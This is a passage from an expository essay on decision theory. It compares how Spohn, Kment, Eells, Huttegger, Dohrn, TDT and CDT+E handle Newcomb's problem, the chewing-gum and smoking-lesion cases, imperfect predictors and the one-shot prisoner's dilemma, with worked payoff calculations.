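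The reversed graph also fails when two agents predict each other. Suppose Ann and Ben each choose after forecasting the other's choice perfectly. The arrows then run from Ann's choice to Ben's forecast, to Ben's choice, to Ann's forecast, and back to Ann's choice. A causal graph must not contain a loop like this, because there is no first node from which to start the usual product of probabilities.

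The loop can also leave the outcome undefined. If both players copy the choice they forecast, "both cooperate" and "both defect" are both consistent, and nothing in the graph selects one. If Ann copies Ben's choice and Ben does the opposite of Ann's, no combination is consistent. A participant in the discussion accepted that a world with two perfect predictors might be impossible, and noted that the version with a transparent box has the same problem because the player can see the predictor's forecast. This is a serious drawback of the arrow, since people who know each other well often predict each other, though imperfectly.

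### A decision made before the forecast

In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2012), the German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn tries to get the same backward arrow without giving up ordinary causation. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but came to think that two-boxers who complain that the predictor rewards irrationality have a poor idea of rationality. He argues that causal decision theorists should one-box because a decision is a different event from the action it leads to, and may have other effects.

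He explains this with the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka invented in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight tonight shows that you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. The reward depends only on the scan, so by noon you will have no reason to drink. Since you can foresee this, it seems that you cannot form the intention.

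Spohn distinguishes the action of drinking from the decision to drink and gives the decision its own node. The value of a decision node is a whole state of mind, made up of beliefs and desires that result in an intention. If you put off the decision until noon, it comes too late to affect the scan, and you should decide not to drink. If you decide before midnight, the decision causes both the scan result and the drinking. The $10,000 is worth feeling awful for a few hours, so you should decide to drink, and at noon you carry out your decision without reconsidering it. Spohn counts a state of mind as a decision only if it excludes plans to reconsider.

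He treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. In his graph, the decision to one-box has an arrow to the predictor's forecast and another to the action. Both arrows represent ordinary causation that runs forward in time. The agent is choosing what to decide, and its decision influences the forecast, so it should decide to one-box.

Ellery Eells, who argued that even evidential theorists should take both boxes, had also included the decision in his graph. In his version, an unknown earlier factor causes both the forecast and the decision, whereas Spohn makes the decision itself the common cause.

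This lets him distinguish among correlations in a way that the weighted sum and the surviving edges do not. He compares two versions of a story about smoking. In the first, a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking is harmless. A person with the desire should smoke, because abstaining would not remove the gene. In the second, the desire itself causes cancer, but not through smoking. A rational person who knew this would not want to smoke, and so would not smoke. The correlation between smoking and cancer matters only in the second version, because there the agent's own motivating state produces it.

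### Where the backward arrow comes from

An agent normally deliberates with a graph that shows its possible actions and their surroundings but not its own decision. Spohn therefore needs a rule for removing the decision node, and the case for one-boxing depends on a detail of this rule.

1. The full graph has arrows from the decision to the forecast and to the action, and from both of these to the payoff.
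2. Removing the decision leaves the forecast and the action correlated, so the smaller graph needs an arrow between them. Spohn's general rule for removing a common cause draws this arrow from the earlier event to the later one, which here means from the forecast to the action.
3. Before using the graph to choose, the agent deletes all arrows into its action, as in any intervention. The arrow from the forecast disappears, and CDT recommends two-boxing again.

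For decision nodes, Spohn changes step 2 so that the arrow always starts at the action, even if it runs backward in time. Step 3 then leaves the arrow from action to forecast in place, and one-boxing has the higher expected payoff by the usual amounts, assuming the decision produces a 99% accurate forecast. He calls this a shadow arrow because it represents the decision's role as a common cause of the action and the forecast, not an influence of the action on the past.

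Spohn argues that the timing of a side effect should not matter. Suppose a decision to lie makes someone blush. If the blush comes after the lie, the general rule draws an arrow from the lie to the blush, and that arrow is kept. If the blush comes first, the arrow runs the other way and is deleted. The causal structure is the same in both cases, so Spohn thinks the agent should keep the information in both. A two-boxer could agree that the cases should be treated alike but delete both arrows, since the lie does not cause the blush in either. Which repair is right depends on whether the agent is choosing an action or a decision.

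Spohn's agent also knows which decision situation it is in. If it used the full graph, this knowledge would screen off its action from the forecast, as Eells said. But Spohn leaves this knowledge out of the smaller model that determines the choice, because he thinks the smaller model contains everything relevant to choosing.

He considers his account a form of CDT because all the arrows in the full graph are causal, and because the agent's actions still have no causes or probabilities in the model used for choosing. He adds that two-boxing cannot define CDT, since Eells reached it while defending an evidential theory.

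The timing of the decision is a more serious difficulty. In Newcomb's problem, the agent usually learns about the boxes only after the predictor has left, so its decision seems to come too late to influence the prediction. Spohn answers that a rational agent may have been committed to one-boxing all along and only discovers this when it deliberates. He compares this to the belief that no polar bears live in Africa, which most people hold without ever having considered the question. He concedes that this may be the weak point in his account of Newcomb's problem, although it does not affect his solution to the toxin puzzle. If the agent is still undecided when it reaches the boxes, his analysis of late decisions implies that it should take both. TDT avoids this difficulty because it treats the decision as the output of a computation, which is not tied to a particular time.

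Spohn's decision node is a physical state of one person, like the innards in Salamon's comparison. His graph therefore gives an agent no reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with an independently built copy it has never interacted with, whereas TDT and CDT+E both recommend cooperating.

Poellinger replies to Spohn with epistemic contours, which stay closer to Nozick's story. A contour connects the choice directly to the forecast, so the agent does not need to have decided before it heard of the problem.

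### Letting determinism set the weights

Boris Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, returns to a weighted sum of EDT and CDT, but sets the weights by how likely the agent thinks it is that facts beyond its influence determine its choice. He starts from a bet that the philosopher Arif Ahmed devised as an objection to CDT.

You can raise your arm or keep it down. Either action places a bet on the claim that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws of nature, guaranteed that you would keep your arm down. You are certain that determinism is true and that you cannot affect the past or the laws.

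| | Keeping it down was inevitable | It was not inevitable |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Raising your arm pays $9 more in each column, and your action does not affect which column is correct, so CDT recommends raising it. But if you raise your arm, it was not inevitable that you would keep it down, so you are certain to lose $1. If you keep it down, you are certain to win $1. Kment agrees with Ahmed that you should keep it down, as EDT recommends.

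He thinks CDT goes wrong by considering a case that the agent knows to be impossible, in which the past and the laws guarantee one action and the agent performs the other. In deliberation, he argues, you should hold fixed whatever you are certain your decision does not affect. You should also evaluate each option on the assumption that these unaffected facts leave it possible. Write D for the claim that the unaffected facts determine your choice, and ◇a for the claim that they leave action a possible. Kment shows that his theory then gives:

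value of a = P(D | ◇a) × (EDT value of a, given D) + P(not D | ◇a) × (CDT value of a, given not D)

An agent certain that D is true follows EDT, so it takes one box. An agent certain that D is false follows CDT, so if it thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty, it values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000.

Most people are unsure about determinism. Suppose an agent thinks D is 10% likely and gives each choice a probability of one half whether or not D is true. The unaffected facts leave one-boxing possible if D is false (90% likely) or if D is true and they determine one-boxing (5% likely). The weight on EDT is therefore 5/95, or about 5.3%, and it is the same for two-boxing. One-boxing is worth about $525,800 and two-boxing about $475,200.

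The threshold for the weight is 1/980, as in Nozick's sum. With these assumptions, the weight reaches it when the agent's probability for D is 2/981, or about 0.2%. Kment's theory favors neither answer in principle, but in this problem it recommends one-boxing to almost anyone who takes determinism seriously.

The theory is incompatible with the usual dominance principle, which would require two-boxing whatever you believe about determinism. Kment argues that Ahmed's bet is a counterexample to that principle, because raising your arm dominates keeping it down but is sure to lose. He replaces it with a dominance principle that applies only if the probability of each state is the same whichever option you assume to be possible. In Newcomb's problem, that condition holds if you are certain that nothing determines your choice, and fails if you are certain that something does.

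The causal theorist James Joyce defends CDT's answer to a version of Ahmed's bet. He argues that if the past and the laws determine what you do, you do not really face a choice, so you should evaluate your options assuming that they don't. Kment replies with another bet, in which you are almost certain that determinism is true. Betting on determinism pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false, while betting against it costs $1,000,000 if it is true and pays $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, you should ignore the case where determinism is true and bet against it to win the dollar. This is a strong objection to a general rule of ignoring determinism, though one can reject Joyce's rule without accepting Kment's.

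### A jump at certainty

Kment's theory has an odd consequence. Suppose you are certain that the past gives one of your options a 99% chance but doesn't fully determine your choice. Under the theory, you then value one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. These values stay the same if the chance rises to 99.9% or 99.99%. But once you become certain that the past fully determines your choice, they change to $990,000 and $11,000, even though the predictor's accuracy is 99% in every case.

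Kment replies that the jump follows from evaluating each option on the assumption that it is possible. While there is a small chance of doing otherwise, both options are possible, so assuming that either one is possible gives you no information about the box. Once that chance is gone, assuming that one-boxing is possible amounts to assuming that you will one-box, which raises the probability of a full box from 50% to 99%. This correctly identifies the source of the jump, but it does not explain why a chance of one in ten thousand should matter so much when the predictor is no less accurate.

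The rule can also recommend betting against what you believe. In another of Kment's examples, you have to assert or deny that a certain deterministic principle L is a law, and you care only about saying something true. There are three possibilities:

- With probability 60%, L is true and the past determines that you will deny it.
- With probability 10%, L is true and the past determines that you will assert it.
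- With probability 30%, L is false and nothing determines what you will say.

In Kment's example, L is 70% likely to be true and your answer is no evidence either way, so EDT recommends asserting L. Kment's rule scores the assertion by setting aside the 60% case, where asserting L is impossible. L is true in 10 of the remaining 40 percentage points, so the assertion has a 1/4 chance of being true. The rule scores the denial by setting aside the 10% case. L is false in 30 of the remaining 90 points, so the denial has a 1/3 chance of being true. The rule therefore recommends denying a principle you think is probably true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, because the 60% case is useless to someone considering an assertion.

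For Newcomb's problem, the theory's main limitation is that it treats a predictor and a gene alike. An agent certain of determinism follows EDT in both cases, so if it has not yet noticed its taste for gum, it will refuse to chew because chewing would be bad news. An agent certain that its choices are undetermined will chew the gum and take both boxes. Spohn, by contrast, can recommend both chewing and one-boxing to the same agent, because the gene causes the desire for gum, while the decision to one-box causes the forecast.

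## Correlations that give no reason to act

An agent that takes one box because the choice is evidence of a good outcome may also give up chewing gum, since chewing is evidence of a bad one. Critics of EDT consider giving up gum a clear mistake because the gum does no harm. A theory meant to improve on both EDT and CDT therefore has to recommend both chewing the gum and taking one box.

### The chewing-gum case

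In the chewing-gum case, Yudkowsky imagines a study that finds far more fatal throat abscesses among people who chew gum than among those who don't. A second study traces the difference to a gene that makes both chewing gum and developing abscesses more likely. Gum kills the bacteria that form abscesses, so chewing it lowers the death rate whether or not people have the gene.

| | Chew | Abstain |
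|---|---|---|
| Gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| No gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Yudkowsky also gives overall death rates of 90% for chewers and 10% for abstainers, but these don't fit the table. The overall rate for chewers is an average of 89% and 8%, so it can't be above 89%, and the rate for abstainers can't be below 11%. Suppose instead that 90% of chewers and 10% of abstainers carry the gene, and that half of all people chew, so that half of all people carry it. The overall rates are then:

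- Chewers: 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% = 80.9%
- Abstainers: 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11% = 19.8%

Chewers die more often than abstainers overall, but less often among both carriers and non-carriers. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox.

An evidential agent that knows only these statistics compares the 80.9% death rate among chewers with the 19.8% rate among abstainers, and abstains. CDT intervenes on the choice, which leaves the probability of the gene at 50%. The risk of death is then 48.5% for chewing and 55% for abstaining, so CDT recommends chewing. It would recommend chewing whatever the probability of the gene, because chewing has the lower death rate with or without the gene.

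Abstaining raises the agent's risk by three or ten percentage points and does not change its genes. David Lewis called this kind of choice "the ostrich's useless policy of managing the news" (quoted in Daniel Dohrn's *Egan and Agents*).

The problem has several other versions. In Gibbard and Harper's version, King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. Kings who do this often face revolts, but only because uncharismatic kings are more likely both to do it and to provoke a revolt by how they carry themselves. In the best-known version, the smoking lesion, smoking is assumed to be harmless, and a lesion causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Yudkowsky prefers the chewing-gum version because smoking actually causes cancer, and people find it hard to reason from a premise they know is false.

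Altair uses toxoplasmosis, an infection that people can catch from cats and that may, according to some speculation, make them fonder of cats. Let s be the pleasure of adoring cats and B the harm from the symptoms of the infection. EDT recommends adoring cats only if

s / B > P(symptoms | adore cats) − P(symptoms | don't adore cats)

If cat lovers are five percentage points more likely to have symptoms, the pleasure of adoring cats must be worth more than a twentieth of the harm from the symptoms. Altair objects that this condition should not apply, because adoring cats does not cause the infection.

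### How TDT and CDT+E set the gene aside

Nozick's challenge is to name a relevant difference between Newcomb's problem and cases like this one. Yudkowsky's first answer is that even a CDT agent would commit to one-boxing before the predictor examined it, but it would never have a reason to commit to avoiding gum, because whether it has the gene was settled at birth. So the two problems differ even by CDT's standards. A two-boxer can accept this and add that by the time of the choice, it is too late to influence the predictor.

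TDT can still distinguish the cases at that point. Suppose first that the gene works by giving people an urge to chew. In the graph, the gene has arrows to the urge and to abscesses. The urge and the logical node N both have arrows to the agent's choice, and the choice has an arrow to abscesses. No arrow runs from N to the gene.

A TDT agent takes account of what it knows about itself before it sets N. If 90% of people with the urge carry the gene, and 10% of people without it do, the risks are:

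| What the agent notices | Chance of the gene | Risk of death if N = chew | Risk of death if N = abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| An urge to chew | 90% | 80.9% | 90.2% |
| No urge | 10% | 16.1% | 19.8% |

The urge screens off the gene from N, so the agent compares the two risks within a single row, and chewing is safer in both rows. An evidential agent that ignores its urge compares the 80.9% risk in the first row with the 19.8% risk in the second, although its choice cannot change which row it is in.

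CDT+E reaches the same answer without a logical node. A gene does not compute a decision, so it has no program for the agent to compare with its own, and it cannot belong to the agent's entanglement class. The class might include other people who reason about gum in the same way, but their chewing has no effect on the agent's throat. The agent therefore makes the same calculation as under CDT and chews the gum.

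### A gene that changes the decision procedure

The answer is less obvious if the gene affects the way a person decides. Yudkowsky arrives at this variant by asking how the correlation could persist once people know about it. If everyone followed CDT, everyone who had read the research would chew, so chewing would no longer be evidence of the gene among them.

He therefore imagines a population in which people without the gene follow a simple form of EDT that ignores their urges, and they abstain. The gene turns its carriers into a different kind of decision theorist, and they all chew. Louie, a carrier, has to decide whether to chew and may not know which kind of decision theorist he is.

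The graph now has two logical nodes. E is the output of the evidential computation, which is "abstain", and X is the output of the carriers' computation, which is "chew". Both have arrows to a person's choice, and the gene determines which one controls it by determining which computation the person carries out. The gene has no arrow to E or X because it doesn't affect what either computation returns.

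Yudkowsky treats carriers as sharing one computation, even though their names and circumstances differ. If Mary and Norman each ask whether someone of their own name should chew, replacing the name with "I" gives both of them the same question, "Should I chew?"

For someone who conditions on the choice alone, the choice now correlates perfectly with the gene. Chewing implies the gene and an 89% risk of death, while abstaining implies no gene and an 11% risk. Yudkowsky objects that if Louie and the other carriers all run the same computation, he can't consistently suppose that he abstains while they all chew. If X returned "abstain", every carrier would abstain, and abstaining would no longer be evidence against having the gene.

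Suppose Louie thinks he has an even chance of being a carrier. Setting X to "chew" gives a risk of 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 11% = 50%, since he abstains if he is not a carrier. Setting X to "abstain" gives 55%. If he knows he is a carrier, the risk is 89% if he chews and 99% if he abstains. The causal answer, which is to chew, therefore holds in this variant too.

This solution has a gap, because a TDT agent that doesn't know which computation it runs doesn't know which logical node to set. The gap doesn't matter here, since setting E to "chew" would also lower the risk, but it would matter in a problem where carriers and non-carriers should act differently.

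A CDT+E agent has less of this uncertainty because it must know its own program to compare it with others. If Louie knows how carriers reason, he can tell from the comparison that he is one. Mary and Norman may then join his class, but supposing that they all abstain would not change anyone's genes, so Louie still compares 89% with 99%.

### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT reply that a sensible evidential agent would also chew. An agent that feels an urge to chew already has evidence that it carries the gene. Given the urge, chewing is no further evidence of the gene and still protects against abscesses, so EDT compares a risk of 80.9% with chewing to 90.2% without it and recommends chewing. The same holds for an agent that looks for an urge and finds none. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the feeling, or tickle, that reveals the hidden cause.

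The defence works well in many versions of the problem. *The Smoking Lesion Doesn't Really Distinguish EDT from CDT*, an online post, describes a lesion that makes people enjoy smoking and that nobody can test for, and questions whether EDT gives the wrong answer there. This doubt is reasonable, since smokers usually know whether they enjoy smoking. But the defence requires that the agent can observe the urge and that the gene affects the choice only through it. It fails if the cause is unconscious, and it does not cover Louie, whose gene works without any urge.

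Huw Price defends EDT without relying on a noticeable feeling. In his example, which Dohrn retells, a chocolate lover named Coco learns that a pre-migraine state causes both migraines and chocolate eating. If Coco abstains only to avoid bad news, his reason for abstaining has nothing to do with whether he is in the pre-migraine state. Most people who abstain don't want chocolate, so statistics about them don't give the probability he needs. Price concludes that Coco should ignore the correlation and eat the chocolate.

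This is a good reason to distrust the statistics, but it doesn't show that the correlation is zero for people like Coco. Dohrn answers that an agent who lacks the right probability still has to make a best guess, and that the known statistics are a natural starting point.

### Eells's meta-tickle defence

*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) explains how Ellery Eells tried to remove the need for a special feeling. Eells assumed that a hidden cause can make a rational person choose something only by giving that person beliefs and desires that make it the best choice. The choice therefore gives no further evidence about the hidden cause to a person who already knows those beliefs and desires. Eells called this knowledge a metatickle. In the gum case, it makes the choice independent of the gene, so EDT recommends chewing.

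The argument also applies to Newcomb's problem, because whatever the predictor detected in the agent's mind leads to the choice through the agent's beliefs and desires. Once the agent knows these, the choice gives no further evidence about the box's contents, which is why Eells thought EDT recommends two-boxing. Yudkowsky remarks that most decision theorists at the time favoured two-boxing, so they counted this result in the defence's favour.

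An agent may not know its final beliefs when it starts to deliberate. In Eells's proposal, the agent makes a tentative decision, treats that decision as evidence, and reconsiders, repeating these steps until its decision is stable. Yudkowsky objects that this process is not guaranteed to end.

Brian Skyrms found a more specific problem. Let g be the probability of a full box given one-boxing minus its probability given two-boxing. EDT values one-boxing above two-boxing by

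$1,000,000 × g − $1,000

so it favours one-boxing whenever g is above 0.001. Skyrms assumes that the agent becomes more confident of choosing whichever option currently looks better. He also assumes that g shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either choice, because the agent then knows its own mind.

Suppose x is the agent's probability of two-boxing and g = 3.92 × x × (1 − x). An undecided agent has x = 0.5 and g = 0.98, the usual value for a 99% predictor. One-boxing looks much better, so x falls, and g falls with it. When x reaches about 0.00026, g is 0.001 and the two options have the same value. If x falls further, two-boxing looks better and x rises again. The agent therefore remains about 99.97% sure that it will one-box, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts", as Skyrms put it. In this example, the agent settles on two-boxing only if it starts out more than 99.97%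 sure that it will two-box.

Eells responded with a different model of deliberation, in which the agent also cares about how soon it reaches a decision. Huttegger objects that this concern adds a new element to EDT, and that it is unclear whether it would lead to two-boxing even then.

Huttegger's own repair drops Skyrms's assumption that the correlation disappears only as the agent becomes certain of a choice. In his model, the two conditional probabilities of a full box move towards each other throughout deliberation, and once equal they stay equal. The agent may lean towards one-boxing at first, but the difference between the two probabilities, g, keeps shrinking even while the agent is undecided. When g falls below 0.001, two-boxing becomes more attractive, and the agent ends up certain of choosing it. He concludes that EDT and CDT agree more widely than philosophers had thought, and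 conflict only when an agent expects not to be fully effective.

Huttegger's model shows that Eells's position is coherent, but not that the correlation should disappear, because Huttegger assumes that it does. The assumption is plausible in the ordinary gum case, since the gene's effect on the throat doesn't depend on the outcome of the agent's deliberation. It fails in Louie's case, because his gene changes the procedure that turns beliefs and desires into a choice.

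The assumption also fails for Andy and his exact copy. Andy may know all his beliefs and desires and still not have worked out which choice they lead to, so his choice remains evidence of what the copy chose.

Yudkowsky wanted a tickle defence that recommended both chewing and one-boxing, and complained that nobody had explained why it should apply to the gum case and not to Newcomb's problem. The logical node provides an explanation. Knowing one's urges screens off the choice from the gene, but knowing one's whole physical state does not screen off the choice from a copy's choice. An evidential agent that knew its urges and included logical nodes in its graph would chew the gum and take one box, as a TDT agent would. The ordinary gum case is therefore evidence against ignoring one's urges, and only weak evidence against conditioning on one's choice.

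### When the other subjects reasoned as you do

Some evidentialists reject the tickle defence and accept the supposedly absurd answer. The LessWrong post *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* takes this position on Newcomb's soda, a problem from Yudkowsky. In a double-blind trial, each subject drinks one of two sodas and then chooses an ice cream. One soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other for vanilla, and 90% of subjects choose the matching flavour. Anyone who drank the chocolate soda receives $1,000,000, and anyone who chooses vanilla ice cream receives $1,000.

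The desire is unconscious, so the subject has no tickle to notice. If each soda is equally likely, EDT values chocolate ice cream at 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and vanilla at 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. CDT recommends vanilla, since choosing a flavour can't change which soda the subject drank.

The post's defence of chocolate depends on what the other subjects knew. If they had never heard of a link between soda and ice cream, their choices are a poor guide to the choices of someone who has, and vanilla is the better choice. But if they knew everything you know, reasoned about it as you do, and still chose the matching flavour 90% of the time, you have no reason to think you're an exception. The post treats the gum case the same way and recommends abstaining if the people in the study knew about the gene.

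This distinction is useful because a correlation among uninformed people often disappears once they understand it. A commenter replied that the second kind of trial is hardly possible, because if subjects consistently applied a decision theory they held before drinking, the soda would not affect their choices and there would be no correlation. The post's author answered that the soda might influence which decision theory a subject finds convincing. The commenter said that in that case drinking the vanilla soda would turn you into a causal theorist, and your earlier reasoning would have been wasted.

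The author's answer turns the soda problem into a version of Louie's. As in his case, we can ask what would happen if everyone who reasons in a certain way chose differently. If all subjects took chocolate, half would still have drunk the vanilla soda, and the average payment would be $500,000. If all took vanilla, the average would be $501,000. But in Newcomb's problem, nearly everyone would receive a million dollars if everyone took one box. A defender of chocolate can correctly say that the 90% correlation disappears if all subjects choose alike, but then the advice to take chocolate depends on a correlation that would vanish if everyone followed that advice.

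### Dohrn's equalised credences

Dohrn proposes to repair EDT by changing the probabilities that an agent puts into its formula. He suggests that this is necessary when the agent's options are evidence about a feature of the world that matters to the agent but that the options cannot influence. For example, what Coco eats is evidence about whether he is in a pre-migraine state, but doesn't affect whether he is in it. EDT gives the state a different probability under each option, so it treats the options as different in a way that Coco knows they are not.

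When EDT fails the test, the agent should replace these conditional probabilities with fictive ones that are equal for all options. The agent uses them for this decision only and keeps its real beliefs. Dohrn's default is to average the original probabilities. In his example, a migraine is worth −100 and eating chocolate +1, and the pre-migraine state always leads to a migraine. The probability of that state is 90% if Coco eats chocolate and 20% if he abstains, so the fictive probability is 55% for both options.

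| | Eat chocolate | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary EDT | −89 | −20 |
| EDT with equalised probabilities | −54 | −55 |

Coco should now eat the chocolate. In Yudkowsky's gum case, the average probability of the gene is 50%, so the revised theory compares 48.5% with 55%, as CDT does at even odds.

Any other equal probability would give the same recommendation in both cases, so the averaging doesn't affect the recommendations there. Dohrn needs it for a problem that Andy Egan devised against CDT. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He thinks he is probably not one, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press it, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. If he is sure enough that he is not a psychopath, CDT recommends pressing the button.

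Dohrn again averages 90% and 20% to get a 55% probability that Paul is a psychopath. He sets the value of a world rid of psychopaths at 20, of Paul's death at −100, and of being a psychopath at −10. Pressing then has an expected value of −51.5 and refraining −5.5, so Paul should not press the button. Pressing would not make Paul a psychopath, but it would kill him if he is one, so that risk still counts against pressing.

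Averaging is harder to justify. Dohrn considers using Paul's original low probability of being a psychopath for both options, but rejects this partly because Paul would then press the button. He defends averaging as an even-handed treatment of the two conditional probabilities, but also allows a risk-averse agent to give more weight to the more alarming one. Two agents with the same beliefs and desires may therefore get different advice.

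In Newcomb's problem, the repair removes the reason to one-box that TDT and CDT+E are meant to provide. The opaque box's contents matter to the agent, are correlated with the agent's choice, and are causally independent of it, so they meet the same conditions as Coco's pre-migraine state. The repair therefore treats the box as equally likely to be full whichever choice the agent makes, which makes two-boxing better by $1,000. Dohrn accepts this result.

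## Imperfect predictors and partners who are not copies

Under both TDT and CDT+E, an agent counts a correlation with an exact copy's choice and ignores a correlation with a gene. Most real predictors and partners fall between these two cases. A good judge of character predicts people without running copies of their minds, and two players who reason alike still differ in many ways. Both theories therefore need a way to handle correlations that hold only some of the time.

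### A forecast that can be wrong

TDT represents the predictor's error in the arrow from the agent's logical node to the prediction, so it gives the same values as EDT when the prediction matches the node 99% of the time.

In Yudkowsky's example of how such a forecast might arise, the real Andy will choose in a room with green walls. The predictor simulates a million Andys in rooms of every colour except green and finds that 999 of every 1,000 take one box. It then predicts with 99.9% confidence that the real Andy will do the same. At that accuracy, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $999,000 and two-boxing $2,000.

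A computation includes the values of all its inputs, so strictly speaking, Andy in a blue room carries out a different computation from Andy in a green one. Nobody has proved that the two give the same answer, but we expect them to because the colour of the walls is irrelevant to the problem. The colour would matter if Andy knew that only the real room was green, since an Andy who saw blue walls would then know that he was a simulation and might choose differently.

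Mathematicians already use shortcuts with known error rates. Yudkowsky's example is the Rabin-Miller test for prime numbers, which doesn't require searching for a number's factors. Each round passes a composite number with probability at most 1/4, so ten independent rounds pass one with probability less than one in a million.

TDT's recommendation depends on where the predictor's errors occur as well as how often. Yudkowsky considers an Andy so unstable that tiny disturbances split the simulations of him 70 to 30. Suppose a random disturbance reverses Andy's reasoned decision 30% of the time, both in the simulations and in the real room, and that the predictor goes by the majority of its simulations. If his reasoning returns "one-box", the predictor fills the box, and Andy leaves with at least $1,000,000 even if a disturbance makes him take both. If his reasoning returns "two-box", the predictor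 leaves the box empty. Andy's reasoning therefore completely determines what the predictor does, even though the predictor is right in only 70% of games.

A predictor can be accurate even if nobody's reasoning affects what it does. If 99% of people take one box, a predictor that fills the box for everybody is right 99% of the time. An agent that knows the box is always filled should take both boxes under TDT, CDT or EDT. If Andy always acts on his decision, TDT recommends one-boxing when setting N to "one-box" instead of "two-box" raises the probability of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points.

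### Giving entanglement a probability

CDT+E as published does not account for error rates of this kind. Without a proof that the predictor's decision matches its own, the agent takes both boxes, even if it is 99% sure that they match.

As a remedy, the proposal suggests a graph with several alternative decision nodes under a common parent, which would determine which of them acts. The agent would assign each alternative a probability, and a proved match would be the special case with probability 1. The authors did not carry this out, partly because they knew of no proof software that could handle probabilities for the kind of logic they used. The calculation is simple once someone supplies the probability.

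Suppose the predictor copies Andy's decision with probability q. Otherwise it acts independently of him and fills the box with probability r.

- One-boxing: $1,000,000 × q + $1,000,000 × (1 − q) × r
- Two-boxing: $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − q) × r

The terms with r are the same in both lines, so one-boxing is better by $1,000,000 × q − $1,000. Andy should therefore one-box whenever q is greater than 0.001, however often an independent predictor would fill the opaque box.

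This matches the threshold for EDT. If the predictor flips a coin whenever it doesn't copy Andy, it is right with probability q + (1 − q)/2. A q of 0.001 then gives an accuracy of 50.05%, and a q of 0.98 gives the usual 99%.

TDT can represent the same uncertainty. Yudkowsky suggests adding a "gating variable", a node that determines which of several possible computations the predictor runs. If the predictor runs Andy's computation with probability q, the calculation is the same as above.

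The threshold is so low because the two prizes differ so much in size. If the opaque box could hold a billion dollars, a q of one in a million would be enough. CDT+E acknowledges that its agents could fall for a version of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous reward determines the choice. It argues that this is no worse than the ordinary version, since the agent discounts the reward by its probability in both.

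For the calculation to work, q has to be the probability that the other party's decision would follow the agent's in the situation at hand. The probability of entanglement can be too low, because entanglement as CDT+E defines it requires two agents to agree for every possible belief. In the earlier example, one person carries an umbrella when they think the chance of rain is above 0.5, and the other when they think it is above 0.3. They are certainly not entangled, so q would be zero, yet they do the same thing at every probability of rain outside the range from 0.3 to 0.5. A proof of entanglement together with matching beliefs guarantees that the other party's decision would follow the agent's, but this can also be likely when no such proof exists.

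### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

Partial links matter more in the prisoner's dilemma, where the rewards for cooperating are usually smaller. In a common version, the payoffs to the first player are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

The players choose once, and each cares only about their own payoff. A player gets 2 more by defecting if the partner cooperates and 1 more if the partner defects, so CDT recommends defecting. If both players follow CDT, each gets 1, but each would get 3 if both cooperated.

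If the partner is an exact twin with the same beliefs, TDT and CDT+E both assign a payoff of 3 to cooperating and 1 to defecting, so both recommend cooperating.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described this idea in 1983, before either theory existed, and called it "superrationality". Superrational players expect others like them to reach the same conclusion, so they choose what would be best if everyone chose it. Yudkowsky presents TDT as a formal version of superrationality.

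In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a critique based on his referee report on the FDT paper, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects the case for cooperating. In his example, Twinky and her clone are under arrest. Each gets one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Schwarz thinks a selfish Twinky should confess, and he calls the advice to stay silent insane. He admits he can't prove this from premises both sides accept.

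Schwarz offers another explanation of why cooperation looks attractive. If Twinky cared as much about her clone's sentence as about her own, CDT would recommend silence. Her silence would cut their combined sentence from ten years to two if the clone is silent, and leave it at ten if the clone confesses. Schwarz would build an agent that follows CDT and cares about others, and he thinks evolution may have favoured people like this.

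This may well explain why many people cooperate. But it doesn't address the original problem, which stipulates that neither player cares about the other. Schwarz acknowledges that his caring agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which he thinks almost never arises in practice.

### A partner who is only probably a twin

Let the partner make the same choice as the player with probability q. Otherwise the partner chooses independently and cooperates with probability c. With the payoffs in the table, the expected values are:

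- Cooperating: 3q + (1 − q) × 3c
- Defecting: q + (1 − q) × (1 + 4c)

Cooperating gains 2 if the partner matches the player. If the partner is independent, it loses 1 + c on average. Cooperating is therefore better when 2q is greater than (1 − q)(1 + c), which means

q > (1 + c) / (3 + c)

Here are the results for a player who thinks the partner is 40% likely to match.

| Chance c that an independent partner cooperates | Lowest q for cooperating | Value of cooperating at q = 0.4 | Value of defecting at q = 0.4 |
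|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 42.9% | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 3.0 | 3.4 |

These thresholds are hundreds of times higher than the one in Newcomb's problem. A slight resemblance between two players is enough reason to give up $1,000 for a chance at $1 million, but not to cooperate under these payoffs.

The threshold rises with c because a lone defector gains more from a cooperative partner than from another defector. This is a feature of the payoffs and not of the prisoner's dilemma in general. In Schwarz's example, confessing saves Twinky one year if her partner is silent and five if her partner confesses. If utility is the number of years avoided, she should stay silent when

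q > (5 − 4c) / (9 − 4c)

This threshold falls from about 56% when independent partners always confess to 20% when they never do.

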